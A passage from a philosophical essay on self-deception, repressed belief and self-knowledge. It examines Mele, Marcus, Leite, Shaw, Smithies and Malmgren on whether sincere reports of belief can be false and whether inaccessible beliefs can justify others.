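If Mandelbaum is right, the contrary states that Gendler calls aliefs may be ordinary beliefs. The visitor's report could still be true, but she might also believe the opposite.

### Whether there has to be a real belief

Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, think that philosophers have looked too hard for beliefs in these cases. Fear explains the visitor's trembling, and everyone already knows that fear can persist despite good reasons not to be afraid, so there is no need to posit alief. Someone like Juliet may prefer the company of white students and let that preference influence her evaluations, which would be unjust but wouldn't conflict with her stated belief. Or she may keep her preference out of her grading and be in two minds about intelligence. Crane and Farkas say that her dispositions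 need not determine which description is correct.

On one view, a conscious judgement is like a scientific model in that it makes sense of a messy reality by simplifying it. Sally, for example, is certain that cows suffer but still buys milk and cheese for her children. If she asks herself what she believes about the moral status of animals, she might conclude that they don't matter enough for her to change her habits, or she might equally well reflect on the same facts about herself and become a vegan. On this view, there may be no fact about whether she discovered a belief or formed one.

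Sally's answer may partly create the belief it describes, in which case it can't misreport an earlier one. By contrast, a German speaker who is asked for the German word for "hope" recalls a word they already know.

Their suggestion about taste fits some biased people better than it fits Juliet. A preference for white students' company doesn't explain why a clever remark from a black student surprises her. Her surprise suggests that she expected something else, and an expectation is much closer to a belief than a preference is. Crane and Farkas also say that judgements normally firm up the dispositions behind them, but Juliet has affirmed racial equality many times with very little effect on her dispositions.

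### Self-deception without a hidden truth

A related doubt applies more directly to Marcus's man. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that self-deceived people typically don't believe the truth at any level. His example is Sam, who has long trusted his wife. She now comes home late about two nights a week, and a friend has seen her at a theatre with another man. Sam reasons that she would hide an affair, and wrongly concludes that the outings are innocent.

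According to Mele, someone deceives himself into a new belief if four conditions hold: the belief is false, his wishes bias how he treats the evidence, this bias produces the belief, and the evidence he has favours the opposite. Sam is keeping an old belief, but the same biases can explain that, and he doesn't ever have to believe that Sally is unfaithful.

Ziva Kunda (1987) found bias of this kind when she gave students an article linking caffeine to breast disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced of the link than women who consumed little, while among men the heavy consumers were slightly more convinced. The women who consumed a lot may have read the article more critically, or less carefully, because it threatened them. In either case, they need not have first accepted its conclusion and then hidden that belief from themselves.

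Suppose Sally is unfaithful, but Sam assures his friends that she is faithful while treating her with distrust. Mele says that a suspicion would explain this. Sam can believe that she is faithful and also think there is a significant chance that he is wrong. His report "I believe Sally is faithful" is then true, even though the belief it reports is false.

In a commentary on Mele's article, Audi objects that Mele's account leaves out the tension in self-deception. Audi thinks self-deceivers sincerely say one thing while knowing at some level that it is false. He also thinks people can sincerely avow what they don't believe, so on his account self-deceivers' reports of their beliefs are false. Another commentator, Kent Bach, says that self-deceivers have to keep pushing away a truth that is "dangerously close at hand". But Bach agrees with Mele that they need not believe it, and a nagging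 suspicion might be just as hard to push away.

Mele's account also makes it harder to test for a masked belief by seeing whether the belief returns without new evidence. If the man in Marcus's example one day says his childhood was miserable, he may have only now formed that belief, by weighing his old memories fairly for the first time.

### Suppressed belief as a way of perceiving

In *Suppressed Belief*, Romdenh-Romluc (2007) keeps the idea of a suppressed belief but denies that it is a hidden opinion. In her example, someone resents it when their parents buy their brother a birthday present and tries to undermine him at the parents' house, yet consciously believes that the parents love both children equally. A psychiatrist might say that this person has a suppressed belief that the brother is the favourite.

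Romdenh-Romluc rejects three accounts of the woman's unconscious belief that he is the favourite. The first is that she unconsciously endorses the claim. Romdenh-Romluc objects that a person has to consider a claim to endorse it, and considering is conscious. The second is that another centre of consciousness in her mind endorses it. This wouldn't explain other unconscious beliefs, such as a footballer's beliefs about gaps and opponents, because the footballer acts on them far too quickly for a hidden thinker to consider each one. The third is that the belief is a piece of information that some system in her mind processes, as a computer does. But therapy is supposed to let her give up the belief in the light of her reasons, and people don't have that kind of authority over an information-processing system.

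Her alternative comes from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. She suggests that some beliefs are practised ways of perceiving and responding. A touch-typist's belief about the position of the letters is simply her ability to type. Likewise, the woman sees her brother with jealousy and notices chances to undermine him, and these habits *are* her belief that he is the favourite. In therapy she would find out where the habits came from, see that they have no basis and form new ones.

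When the woman says "I believe they love us equally", she correctly reports her conscious belief. If she adds that no part of her thinks her brother is the favourite, she is wrong, though she could search her mind for that opinion and never find it. The account's weakness is that habits are less specific than opinions. Her behaviour would fit "he is the favourite", but also "he is more talented than I am", or plain dislike.

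### Is the report true?

The table sorts the speakers by whether "I believe that p" is true, false or neither when they say it. These philosophers do not all discuss the same cases, so some entries apply a view to a case that its author does not mention.

| View | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectualism, including Gendler's version with alief | Juliet, the visitor, Ben | – | – |
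| Hunter: belief is what guides conduct | – | Juliet, and Ben as he drives to the bridge | – |
| Frankish: two kinds of belief | Juliet, who also believes the opposite | – | – |
| Marley-Payne: belief relative to a task | Ben, for answering questions | Ben, for driving | – |
| Schwitzgebel: in-between belief | The visitor | – | Juliet, and Ben when he forgets |
| Crane and Farkas: possibly no real belief to find | The visitor | – | Juliet, if nothing settles what she believes |
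| Mele: biased belief without a hidden truth | Sam | – | – |
| Audi: sincere avowal without belief | – | Sam, if he knows the truth at some level | – |
| Romdenh-Romluc: belief as a way of perceiving | The sister, about her conscious belief | The sister, if she denies any contrary belief | – |

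## Whether believing something includes knowing that you believe it

Marcus thinks that nobody can believe something without knowing that they believe it, just as nothing can be red without being coloured. The man in Marcus's example insists that his childhood was happy, and he isn't lying, but Marcus thinks he knows the whole time that he believes it was miserable.

Many philosophers accept something weaker. They agree that people normally know what they believe, at least if they consider the question. Marcus and Schwenkler, in *Assertion and Transparent Self-Knowledge*, describe a natural picture on which people learn about their own beliefs by observing or detecting their own states of mind. If that picture were right, the observation could fail, and a belief could remain unknown to the person who has it. Marcus rejects the picture, with an argument in three premises:

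- (A) A person believes that p only if she is able to assert p honestly.
- (B) She is able to assert p honestly only if she is able to avow the belief that p.
- (C) She is able to avow the belief only if she knows that she has it.

It follows that anyone who believes p knows that she believes it. In Marcus's strict sense, to "avow" a belief is to say with authority, and without relying on observation or evidence, that one has it. Because the argument is valid, a critic has to reject a premise or show that the premises are true only because Marcus uses "belief" too narrowly.

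### What Marcus counts as a belief

For Marcus, a belief is a state about which it makes sense to ask "Why do you believe that?" as a request for reasons to think the claim true. The question can apply even if the believer has a bad reason or none at all. It doesn't apply to the fear that makes someone step back from a floor-to-ceiling window high up in a building, because the person neither has nor relies on evidence that they will fall. Marcus therefore doesn't count such fears, implicit biases or Gendler's aliefs as beliefs. A bias may change in response to evidence, but he thinks nobody holds one on the basis of evidence.

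Marcus also doesn't count the states of animals and very young children as beliefs. A cat learns about its surroundings and acts on what it learns, so he accepts that it thinks, but it can't understand a request for its reasons. Beliefs in his sense require language, and even the concept of belief. Many philosophers would object to this, because they expect a theory of belief to allow that animals, infants and adults all believe things in the same sense.

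Tentative belief is the exclusion that matters most for self-reports. In *Some challenges raised by unconscious belief*, Leite (2024) objects to (A) with the example of someone who believes that a man is reliable but admits that she may have fallen for his charm. She seems to have a belief that she can't honestly assert. Marcus replies that hers is only a "weak belief", like a hunch or an educated guess. He reserves "belief" for the state in which reasoning about what is true comes to an end, which leaves no room for doubt.

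This answers the objection but narrows the thesis considerably. For example, many people who tell a pollster they believe the economy will improve have some doubts, so Marcus's argument doesn't apply to their answers.

### From believing to asserting

Premise (A) depends on what it takes to be able to do something. Marcus imagines a student, Hector, who is able to ace a logic exam. Hector still has this ability when the exam is locked in the professor's desk, when bees are swarming round him, or when a headache stops him from thinking. In the first case he lacks the opportunity to use the ability, and in the other two something masks it.

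Marcus offers a test for whether having some property is enough to give a person an ability. Suppose someone says, "I know she's a chess grandmaster, but how can she beat my five-year-old?" We would assume the speaker has some obstacle in mind, perhaps that the grandmaster is ill, because a grandmaster needs no further ability to beat the child. Similarly, if someone knows that Alma believes something but wonders how she can say so, the natural reply is "What would stop her?" Marcus concludes that believing something is enough to be able to assert it honestly.

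Marcus applies this to a self-deceived painter called William, whose brother Alfred, a celebrated artist, has vanished from public view. While people speculate about where Alfred is, galleries that had ignored William begin to look at his work and give him advice. William believes they only want to reach his brother, but he tells his friends that he is finally about to succeed, and he flies into a rage at any hint of doubt. While he is deceiving himself, he can't honestly say what he believes about the galleries. According to Marcus, he still has the ability to say it, but his dread of returning to his old misery masks that ability.

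The test is less convincing for William than for Alma. It is reasonable to ask about him, "I know he believes it, but how could he honestly say so?", and the reasonable answer is that he is deceiving himself. But self-deception is an obstacle only if it leaves the ability intact, which is the point in dispute. A critic who thinks self-deception removes the ability could give the same answer.

Dispositionalists may also object that if someone has every other disposition that goes with a belief, it isn't obvious why being unable to assert it should matter so much. Marcus replies that the other dispositions can come from something else, such as a visceral fear. Without a link to what the person could assert, he sees no ground for attributing a belief in his sense. This reply will satisfy only those who already accept his sense of belief.

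### From asserting to knowing

Premise (B) concerns people who assert what they believe. Suppose a woman says the subway is safe, and a friend asks, "So you believe it's safe?" If she answered, "Do I? I hadn't realised," her friend would stop treating her first remark as an assertion. It would be just as odd if she said she had noticed the belief straight away, because that would imply she might have missed it.

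Marcus explains this by saying that people assert things intentionally, so they have to know what they are doing. To assert something is to put it forward as what one believes, and the speaker has to understand this. Otherwise, it would be hard to see why "The subway is safe, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, a puzzle philosophers call Moore's paradox.

Marcus bases premise (C) on a link between knowledge and action. A woman can walk to a restaurant *because it is open* only if she knows that it is open. If she relies on misleading evidence, she goes because she believes it is open, which is a different reason. Now suppose someone she trusts tells her that people who believe a certain claim tend to do well on a particular dating site. If she can avow that belief, she can sign up because she has it, and Marcus concludes that she knows she has it. Shaw doubts this step, since a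 person doesn't lose the ability to ride a bicycle by losing awareness of that ability.

People don't normally ask "How do you know that you believe that?" Some philosophers, including Dorit Bar-On according to Marcus, take this as a sign that avowals don't express knowledge. Marcus thinks it shows only that people sometimes treat statements as expressing knowledge without expecting evidence for them.

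His own theory of belief is meant to explain how that is possible. He argues that to believe something is to view it as what one ought to believe. Suppose a poker player asks her opponent whether he will show her his hand if she folds, and he agrees so eagerly that she decides he is bluffing. She would be baffled if someone accepted that his eagerness showed what she ought to believe but then asked why she actually believed it, because for her there is no further step between the two. To be able to say that she believes he is bluffing, she only needs to be able to say what she thinks she ought to believe about him.

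One of Marcus's examples seems to count against this. The CIA shows a man overwhelming evidence that his wife is a Russian spy, and he says that he ought to believe it but can't bring himself to. Marcus answers that the man is examining the evidence in a "disengaged" way, without letting his opinion depend on the result, whereas the poker player is ready to believe whatever her reasoning supports.

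The distinction is plausible, but people don't always know which way they are reasoning. If the husband assumed that he must believe whatever he thought the evidence showed, he would say that he believed his wife was a spy, and he would be wrong about his own belief. Marcus describes William as deliberating in much this way. William considers whether the galleries admire him, perhaps reminding himself that people rarely recognise original work at first, and presents his conclusion as his opinion although he doesn't believe it.

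### Leite's patients

Leite, a philosopher who also trained in psychoanalysis and counselling, draws several of his objections from clinical practice. In a passage that Marcus quotes, he contrasts two patients. One is surprised to find that she has a certain belief and says she never recognised it. The other says she always "kind of knew" she believed it. Leite thinks both had the belief unconsciously, but only the second knew that she had it. If he is right, people can believe things without knowing that they do.

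Marcus agrees that the patients differ, but he thinks the surprised patient only reasoned *as if* she accepted the claim, so she had no belief in his sense. He gives a similar pair of cases about hiring. A man on a search committee marks down female logicians. When a colleague points out the pattern, he accepts that a bias guided him, but he doesn't feel that he is recognising something he already knew. Another man in his position might admit that he did hold a belief about women and had avoided thinking it. Marcus's thesis is only about people like the second man.

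This makes it hard to say what could count against the thesis. A patient might realise, to her surprise, that she believes anger drives people away. Asked why she believes it, she says that her father left home a week after she shouted at him. The reason is a poor one, but the question makes sense to her and she can answer it. Her state therefore seems to pass Marcus's test for belief, even though she has only just discovered it.

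Marcus could say that she only now accepts the claim and the reason for it. But he would need some evidence, other than her surprise, that she didn't accept it earlier. If surprise alone is enough to show that a person had no belief, nobody could ever discover a belief they didn't know they had.

Real patients are also difficult to sort in this way. "I always kind of knew" is itself a self-report about a past state of mind, and the speaker may be projecting her present view onto it. Before therapy, both of Leite's patients might have denied the belief with equal sincerity.

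Leite's other clinical case is a patient who believes deep down that she is worthless and unlovable, but also recognises that this is false. Marcus first replies that she can have an ability without any chance to exercise it. Someone who knows that her mother loves her may unconsciously believe the opposite. As long as she keeps that knowledge, she can't bring the unconscious belief to mind without giving it up. Marcus compares her to a glass that God would hold together whenever it fell, which would still be fragile even though it would never break.

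We can make sense of that glass because we know roughly what makes it fragile and could compare its structure with that of other glasses. It is less clear what would show that someone still has the ability to avow a belief that she could never avow under any circumstances. Marcus would point to the belief itself, since on his account having a belief includes having this ability. Leite would be unlikely to accept that, because he offers his patient as a counterexample to that account.

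Marcus's second reply is that this patient knows of her belief without having it in mind. He thinks she gets closer to having it in mind as she recognises her reactions as effects of the belief. She gradually comes to see things as the belief represents them, and this may lead her to give it up.

When this patient says "I believe that I am worthless", her self-report is true. But it isn't an avowal in Marcus's sense if she has worked out the belief from her own reactions. If she tried to state her view directly, she would give only her considered opinion, that she is not worthless. A report based on self-observation can therefore be right about a belief that the person can't avow.

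*Depression, Judgment, and Belief* (Hildebrand, 2024) raises a related problem about people who sincerely assert harsh judgements of themselves because they are depressed, while also judging that their overall evidence supports the opposite. Hildebrand treats what they believe as a puzzle. Marcus allows that people can believe something despite knowing that they have very good evidence against it, so he could accept that a depressed woman who says "I'm a failure" believes it and is irrational. Leite's patient, by contrast, judges that the claim itself is false.

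### The surgeon and the logic student

People with repressed beliefs may need a therapist's help to bring them to mind. Marcus argues that needing this help doesn't show that they lack the ability to avow those beliefs. A brain surgeon is able to remove a tumour even though he needs nurses, residents and special equipment. He couldn't operate if he were alone in a field, but he would still be an able surgeon.

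Leite thinks a better comparison is with a bright undergraduate who hasn't taken logic. She could pass the final exam after taking the course, but it doesn't follow that she is able to pass it now. Unlike Hector, who already knows logic and only has to get away from the bees, she still has to learn the skill.

Marcus replies that people repress a belief because they were once painfully aware of it, so they must have been able to bring it to mind. Therapy at its best restores that awareness. The undergraduate has never known any logic, so a course would have no earlier awareness to restore.

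This shows that the person once had the ability, but people can lose abilities. A surgeon who operated every week in his thirties may be unable to operate at seventy, however good his nurses are. Knowing what therapy does would help show whether repression leaves the ability in place. If the belief returns on its own once therapy makes the painful thought bearable, the patient still has the ability, like a surgeon who only lacks nurses. If she has to learn to recognise and name feelings that she can't now identify, she is more like the student, who doesn't yet have the ability.

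Many patients may need both kinds of help. The woman in Krickel's example is in love with her best friend's partner. She knew at first what she felt, but she is no longer aware of it because she habitually turns her attention away. She might only need to stop doing this, or she might also have to relearn how to tell attraction from nervousness.

Marcus's reply also covers only people who were once aware of the belief. A six-year-old can be miserable every day without ever thinking that he is having a miserable childhood. If he first thinks so in therapy at forty, he may have formed the belief there. He would then be neither a counterexample to Marcus's view nor an example of repressed self-knowledge. But an observer might not be able to tell his earlier insistence that he had been happy from that of the man in Marcus's example.

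### Shaw on recovering from self-deception

People who stop deceiving themselves seem to learn something about their own minds. In Marcus's example, William's mother asks him to think about why he reacts so explosively when his friends doubt him. He may then feel compelled to admit that he agrees with them. If he has just learned that he believes this, he seems not to have known it before.

Shaw (2024) presses this difficulty in *Marcus on self‐conscious knowledge of belief*. Marcus answers that the forces that suppress William's belief also suppress his knowledge of it, without destroying either. In a passage that Marcus quotes, Shaw replies that we sometimes say a self-deceived person knew the truth all along "on some level". We don't say he knew all along that he knew it, because someone that self-aware would apparently no longer be deceiving himself.

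Marcus answers that people know a huge number of things they aren't thinking about at any given moment, and that what they believe could be among them. This shows that suppressed self-knowledge is possible, but not that William has any.

Marcus has a further argument that William knows what he believes, though he admits it is too quick to be decisive. A burglar doesn't disturb people who have no idea that he is in the house. In the same way, a belief that William was unaware of shouldn't disturb him, yet he is touchy and quick to anger whenever the subject comes up.

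But William's friends are saying something painful, whether or not he knows that he agrees with them. A nagging suspicion that they are right, of the kind Mele describes, would be enough to make him angry. In Krickel's model, too, a feeling eventually diverts attention before the person has any thought about it. If people can react that way, William's rage needn't come from awareness of his belief.

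Marcus also argues from intentional action, using the example of a man who keeps finishing his brother's sentences to undermine him but sincerely says he is trying to help. Marcus holds that people can't do something intentionally without knowing what they are aiming at. On his view, the man must therefore know that he aims to undermine his brother, although he hides this knowledge from himself. Marcus sees no reason why people couldn't repress knowledge of their beliefs if they can repress knowledge of their aims.

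The argument works only if the man aims to undermine his brother. Jealousy might instead make him interrupt without that aim, as nerves make some people talk too fast. Marcus stipulates that the undermining isn't an accidental by-product, but an observer who heard only the interruptions and the denial couldn't rule that out.

Shaw asks what is gained by saying someone has suppressed self-knowledge when nothing in their behaviour shows it. Marcus replies that only a behaviourist would insist on visible signs before attributing a mental state. That is fair in general, but even the visible signs don't help much here. Marcus says that there is no clear commonsense verdict on William, and he thinks it appropriate to use a theory of belief to settle the case. The case therefore can't give that theory much independent support.

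Shaw thinks Marcus could settle for a more modest thesis, that people know about only those beliefs they can easily recall. Marcus responds that the same reasoning would imply that people stop *believing* things when they stop thinking about them. Someone who sees a forecast of rain still believes it when she is thinking about something else, unless she forgets it or changes her mind. Marcus sees no reason to treat her knowledge of that belief differently.

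The comparison is persuasive for the woman who has seen the forecast, because she will say that she expects rain as soon as anyone asks. A man who denies the belief when asked is a different case. Marcus places both on one continuum of access, so he sees no point at which self-knowledge would stop. But self-knowledge might fade gradually, as access does, and Shaw's modest thesis would then be roughly right without a sharp boundary. Her thesis would also explain just as well why people can usually say what they believe, since they mostly report beliefs they can easily recall.

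### Finkelstein and Smithies

The philosopher David Finkelstein describes repression differently. According to *Finkelstein on the difference between conscious and unconscious belief* (2004), a belief is conscious if the person can express it simply by ascribing it to himself, and unconscious if he cannot. A belief that he can ascribe to himself only by inferring it from his own behaviour is therefore unconscious.

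Finkelstein thinks a man with an unconscious belief lacks the ability to avow it, while Marcus thinks he still has that ability. Marcus grants that it is natural to distinguish conscious from unconscious beliefs as Finkelstein does, but objects that being able to avow a belief with a therapist's help is still being able to avow it. This is again the question of whether the man is more like the surgeon or the student. On either view he can't now say what he believes, so the answer makes no difference to someone listening to him today.

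The 2004 paper rejects Finkelstein's proposal and offers another, on which a belief is conscious if the person has ascribed it to himself without relying on evidence about his behaviour, and unconscious otherwise. This makes consciousness depend on what someone has done rather than what he could do, which has some odd results. If Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous but has never told himself or anyone else that he believes this, his belief is unconscious, though he could state it at once. And if ascribing a belief to oneself once is enough, a man who told his sister at fifteen that he believed their childhood was miserable would still have a conscious belief at forty, even if he had since deeply repressed it. Finkelstein's test is closer to what a questioner wants to know, which is whether the person could state the belief if asked.

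In *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, Declan Smithies argues that rational thinkers will know all their beliefs, a thesis that sounds like Marcus's but is different. Gertler (2022), in *Smithies on Self-Knowledge of Beliefs*, calls Smithies's claim the "ubiquity of self-knowledge" thesis. She examines his case for it because the thesis supports his larger account of justification and rationality.

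Smithies's claim is limited to rational thinkers, whereas Marcus's covers everyone who believes anything. The man with the repressed belief therefore challenges Smithies less directly, since Smithies could say that the man is not fully rational. But this limit also makes the thesis less useful for assessing actual self-reports. Before using it to trust someone's word, we would have to know that the speaker is rational in the required sense, and repression is one reason to doubt that.

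Some philosophers hold that people can find out whether they believe something just by considering whether it is true. In an earlier paper, *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, Gertler (2011) argues that this method doesn't give people knowledge of beliefs they aren't thinking about. Considering the question may produce a new belief instead of revealing an old one. If she is right, anyone who thinks that rational people know all their beliefs needs another explanation of how they know the ones they aren't thinking about.

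### Why self-knowledge doesn't guarantee true reports

Suppose that Marcus is right and everyone knows everything they believe. William still tells his friends that the galleries admire his work. If he added "and I really believe that", his report would be false, because he actually believes the galleries are interested in his brother. He wouldn't correct the report even though he knows he has that belief, because whatever keeps him from being aware of the belief also keeps him from being aware of that knowledge.

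The argument also goes only from believing something to knowing that you believe it. In *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, Parrott (2017) distinguishes two claims that philosophers make about how mental states and self-knowledge depend on each other. The first is that a person's mental states depend on her having true beliefs about them. The second is that she can't believe she is in a certain state unless she is in it. Marcus's thesis resembles the first claim, although he denies that self-knowledge is a further belief about a belief. To show that people are right whenever they sincerely say "I believe that p", he would need something like the second.

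Marcus accepts that someone may be unable to tell whether she is expressing a belief or only seems to be, so her capacity to know what she believes is fallible. By his definition, a genuine avowal can't be false, but the definition doesn't help a speaker who can't tell a genuine avowal from an imitation, or her listeners.

If a hundred adults were asked whether they believe that their childhood was happy, then on Marcus's view everyone with a belief about it would know what they believe. The number of true answers would still depend on how many of them were prevented from saying what they believe, and nothing in (A), (B) or (C) bears on that number. Listeners can only ask what would stop each speaker, as Marcus asked about Alma. Usually nothing stops people from saying what they believe about the weather, but when the question is about a painful childhood, there may well be an obstacle that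 neither the speaker nor the listener can see.

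## Whether an inaccessible belief can justify other beliefs

Dana once saw her friend Paul take money from the till of the charity shop where they both volunteered. She has repressed the memory, along with her belief that he stole. Ten years later, a neighbour who may lend Paul money asks whether he is honest. Dana thinks of the loans he has repaid and the awkward truths he has told her, and judges that he is honest. Is her judgement justified?

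A belief or judgement is justified if it is reasonable given what the person has to go on. If Dana remembered the theft, the theft would count heavily against her judgement. Whether her judgement is justified therefore depends on whether something she can't bring to mind is part of what she has to go on. If it is, a repressed belief can presumably support other beliefs, such as the belief that the shop's takings were short that week. As with the man in Marcus's example, we have to stipulate that Dana still has the belief after repressing it.

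Having justification to believe something is different from believing it justifiably. A juror who has heard conclusive evidence that the defendant is guilty has justification to believe it. If he ignores the evidence and believes it only because he dislikes the defendant's face, his belief isn't justified. Similarly, Dana could have justification to believe that Paul is honest and still believe it for bad reasons.

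### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

"The red big ball" sounds wrong to English speakers, though few could state the rule it breaks. On a common account, their minds still represent the rule. This representation guides their speech, as a belief might, but philosophers usually call it subdoxastic, meaning "below belief".

In 1978, the philosopher Stephen Stich discussed what separates these states from beliefs. Malmgren's *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments* attributes to Stich and Gareth Evans the view that people can bring their beliefs to consciousness and combine them freely with one another in inference. For example, someone who believes that the shop shuts at five and that it is now six will conclude that the shop is shut. The rule about adjectives affects how sentences sound to people, but they can't bring it to consciousness or combine it with their beliefs to reach new conclusions.

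The distinction matters because beliefs have to meet standards of rationality that subdoxastic states don't. A linguist might defend a theory that contradicts a rule her own mind follows whenever she speaks. Smithies points out in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* that this doesn't make her irrational. She would be irrational if she *believed* both the rule and its opposite.

Ordinary beliefs are consciously accessible and combine with other beliefs, while rules of grammar lack both features, so in these cases it makes little difference which feature we go by. Repressed beliefs are harder to classify. Dana can't call the theft to mind, but suppose she always offers to count the takings after Paul has had the till, and gives some other reason for it. Her belief then seems to combine with her other beliefs and wishes even though she has no conscious access to it. The repressed belief of the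 man in Marcus's example combines less with his other beliefs, since he never connects it with his belief that people with traumatic childhoods should seek counselling.

### Smithies's case for access

Smithies argues that rational thinkers know all their beliefs, and he also thinks that access alone separates beliefs from subdoxastic states. On his view, to believe something is to be disposed to judge it true on considering the question. He supports this with two variations on Stich's example about the linguist Noam Chomsky. In both, a person's mind represents a principle of grammar, and the person believes that if the principle is true, Chomsky is mistaken.

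In one variation, the principle is accessible but isolated. The person is disposed to judge it true but not to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies finds this irrational because she accepts the "if" statement and is disposed to judge the principle true, which commits her to the conclusion. He argues that only a belief could commit her in this way, so she must believe the principle even though it doesn't combine with her other beliefs.

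In the other variation, the principle is integrated but inaccessible. The person infers from it that Chomsky is mistaken but isn't disposed to judge that the principle is true. Smithies finds this irrational too, because other things being equal, she should refrain from drawing a conclusion when she isn't disposed to judge that its premise is true. He concludes that her representation of the principle doesn't commit her to anything and so isn't a belief, however freely it combines with her beliefs.

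Suppose Dana concludes that Paul shouldn't be left alone with the till, but can't say why. If she isn't disposed to judge that he stole, she resembles the person in the integrated case. Smithies's reasoning implies that she shouldn't draw the conclusion, even though it happens to be sensible.

His other argument draws on a variant of Moore's paradox. Smithies holds that nobody can ever have justification to believe "abominable conjunctions" such as "Paul stole, and I don't have justification to believe that he stole", or "Paul stole, and it's an open question whether I have justification to believe it." But someone could have justification to believe one of these if an inaccessible state could justify a belief about the world without also justifying beliefs about itself. For example, Dana's repressed belief might justify her in believing that Paul stole, while everything she could find by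 reflection suggested that she had no grounds for believing it.

Smithies (2012), in *Moore's Paradox and the Accessibility of Justification*, develops the argument in more detail. Let J*p* mean that a person has justification to believe *p*. His thesis is that J*p* is true exactly when JJ*p* is true, and that not-J*p* is true exactly when J(not-J*p*) is true. In other words, people always have justification to believe the truth about what they have justification to believe. The thesis breaks down into four conditionals, and the one that matters most here says that J*p* implies JJ*p*. Applied to Dana, the argument for it runs as follows:

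1. Suppose Dana has justification to believe that Paul stole, but lacks justification to believe that she has it.
2. For any claim, a person has justification either to believe it, to disbelieve it or to suspend judgement. So Dana has justification to deny, or to suspend judgement on, the claim that she has justification to believe that Paul stole.
3. She therefore has justification both to believe that he stole and to deny or doubt that she has justification to believe it.
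4. It would be irrational to hold these attitudes together, since that would commit her to an abominable conjunction.
5. Nobody can have justification for attitudes that would be irrational to hold together.
6. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Step 5 is open to an objection that Smithies himself raises. A sports fan has good evidence that her team will lose, but knows she can't bring herself to believe it. She has justification to believe "my team will lose and I don't believe that it will". But she can't use this justification, because as soon as she believed the first half, she would no longer have justification to believe the second. Smithies calls such justification "finkish". An opponent could similarly say that Dana has justification for both attitudes, but that doubting her justification would destroy it.

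Smithies replies that a doubt can make a belief unjustified without removing the person's justification to hold it. If someone with a justified belief irrationally comes to doubt her grounds for it, it is reasonable for her to drop the doubt and keep the belief. This is convincing for groundless doubts, but Dana's doubt about whether she has any reason to suspect Paul seems reasonable, given everything she can recall. Her doubt is groundless only if the repressed belief already counts as part of her evidence.

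### Whether a masked belief is accessible

Smithies may well count Dana's repressed belief as accessible. Malmgren quotes the definition from Smithies's book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, on which a state is accessible if its dispositions to cause conscious experiences make it the state it is. A state can meet this definition even if the person can't currently bring it to mind. If repression only masks Dana's disposition to judge that Paul stole, as packing foam masks a glass's fragility, she still has that disposition and therefore the belief.

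Smithies also denies that what people can believe limits what they have justification to believe. In the 2012 paper, he discusses people who, because of drugs, brainwashing or mental illness, can't believe what their evidence supports. He thinks their condition excuses them from blame but doesn't change what they have justification to believe. He compares ideals of justification to ideals of chess, which may be beyond any human player. If repression is like these conditions, Dana is blameless for vouching for Paul, but she may still have justification to believe that he stole.

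Smithies says that believers are disposed to judge "under the right conditions", but which conditions are right affects who counts as a believer. When Dana considers whether Paul has ever stolen, she judges that he hasn't. She may still believe that he stole if the right conditions include several years of successful therapy, but she probably doesn't if they include only her considering the question with an open mind. If therapy is included, it is hard to exclude Leite's undergraduate, who would pass the logic exam after taking a course.

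Smithies holds that every belief is accessible enough to justify other beliefs. On this view, if Dana is still disposed to judge that Paul stole, she has an accessible belief that can count against his honesty. She then has contradictory beliefs, since she is also disposed to judge him honest. If she has lost the disposition to judge that he stole, she no longer believes that he did.

The first option makes the access requirement much weaker than it sounds. The abominable conjunctions are appealing partly because they tie justification to the believer's own perspective. But if masked dispositions count, Dana could search her memory as carefully as possible, report that she has no grounds for suspecting Paul, and be wrong. Smithies's thesis allows this, because it implies only that she has *justification* to believe that she has grounds for suspecting him, not that she could discover them.

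### Malmgren's objections

Malmgren thinks Smithies describes the Chomsky cases too thinly for us to judge them. It is unclear, for instance, why the person in the accessible but isolated case doesn't infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Something may interfere with an inference she would otherwise make, or her mind may be built to keep the principle apart from her beliefs, as human minds normally do with rules of grammar.

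If there is interference, the principle may not be isolated in the relevant sense. Malmgren makes this point about Capgras delusion, in which patients believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse. Smithies cites the delusion as an accessible belief that patients tend not to connect with their other beliefs. Malmgren replies that an impairment probably blocks the connections, so the belief may still be the kind of state that combines freely with others. She allows that failing to draw an inference can seem irrational in such cases, because interference may excuse the failure without justifying it.

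If the person's mind is built to keep the principle apart, Malmgren doubts that the failure is irrational. She finds it implausible that rationality requires people to do what they couldn't do without substantially reconfiguring their minds. On either reading, the case gives little support to the idea that access without integration is enough for belief.

Repression looks much more like interference than like the normal separation of grammar from belief. If the thought of his childhood didn't hurt, Marcus's man would presumably conclude that he might benefit from counselling. By Malmgren's reasoning, repression might excuse his failure to draw that conclusion, but it wouldn't make the failure rational. The same would be true of Dana's failure to take the theft into account when the neighbour asks about Paul.

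Malmgren also distinguishes how a mind works from what rationality requires of it. A state might combine widely with a person's beliefs without being rationally required to be consistent with them, and an isolated state might be consistent with them by luck. Showing that a combination of states is irrational therefore doesn't immediately show which feature makes something a belief.

Malmgren's most direct challenge to Smithies is a different view of justification, which she sketches but doesn't defend in detail. Beliefs can justify other beliefs only if they are justified themselves. But a conscious perceptual experience, such as seeing a mug, can justify the belief that there is a mug, even though it makes no sense to ask whether the experience itself is justified. She suggests that some inaccessible states might also justify beliefs without being open to justification, provided they are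 significantly integrated with the person's attitudes.

On this view, whether Dana's memory of the theft can justify anything depends on how much of her thinking and behaviour it influences. If it affects whom she trusts with money, what she expects of Paul and when she offers to count the takings, it might justify her caution even though she can't recall it. If it only makes her stomach tighten at the sound of a till, it is probably too isolated to justify anything.

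Smithies has another explanation of how Dana's caution could be justified. In a discussion below *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, he considers a patient with blindsight, who has no conscious vision in part of the visual field but can accurately guess what is there. Once the patient learns that his guesses are reliable, he can reason that he is inclined to guess there is an X, that his guesses are usually right, and so there is probably an X. Dana could reason the same way if her unease about people had usually proved well founded. Her evidence would then be her unease and its track record, both of which she can bring to mind. If she has never checked the track record, Smithies's explanation doesn't apply, but Malmgren's still might.

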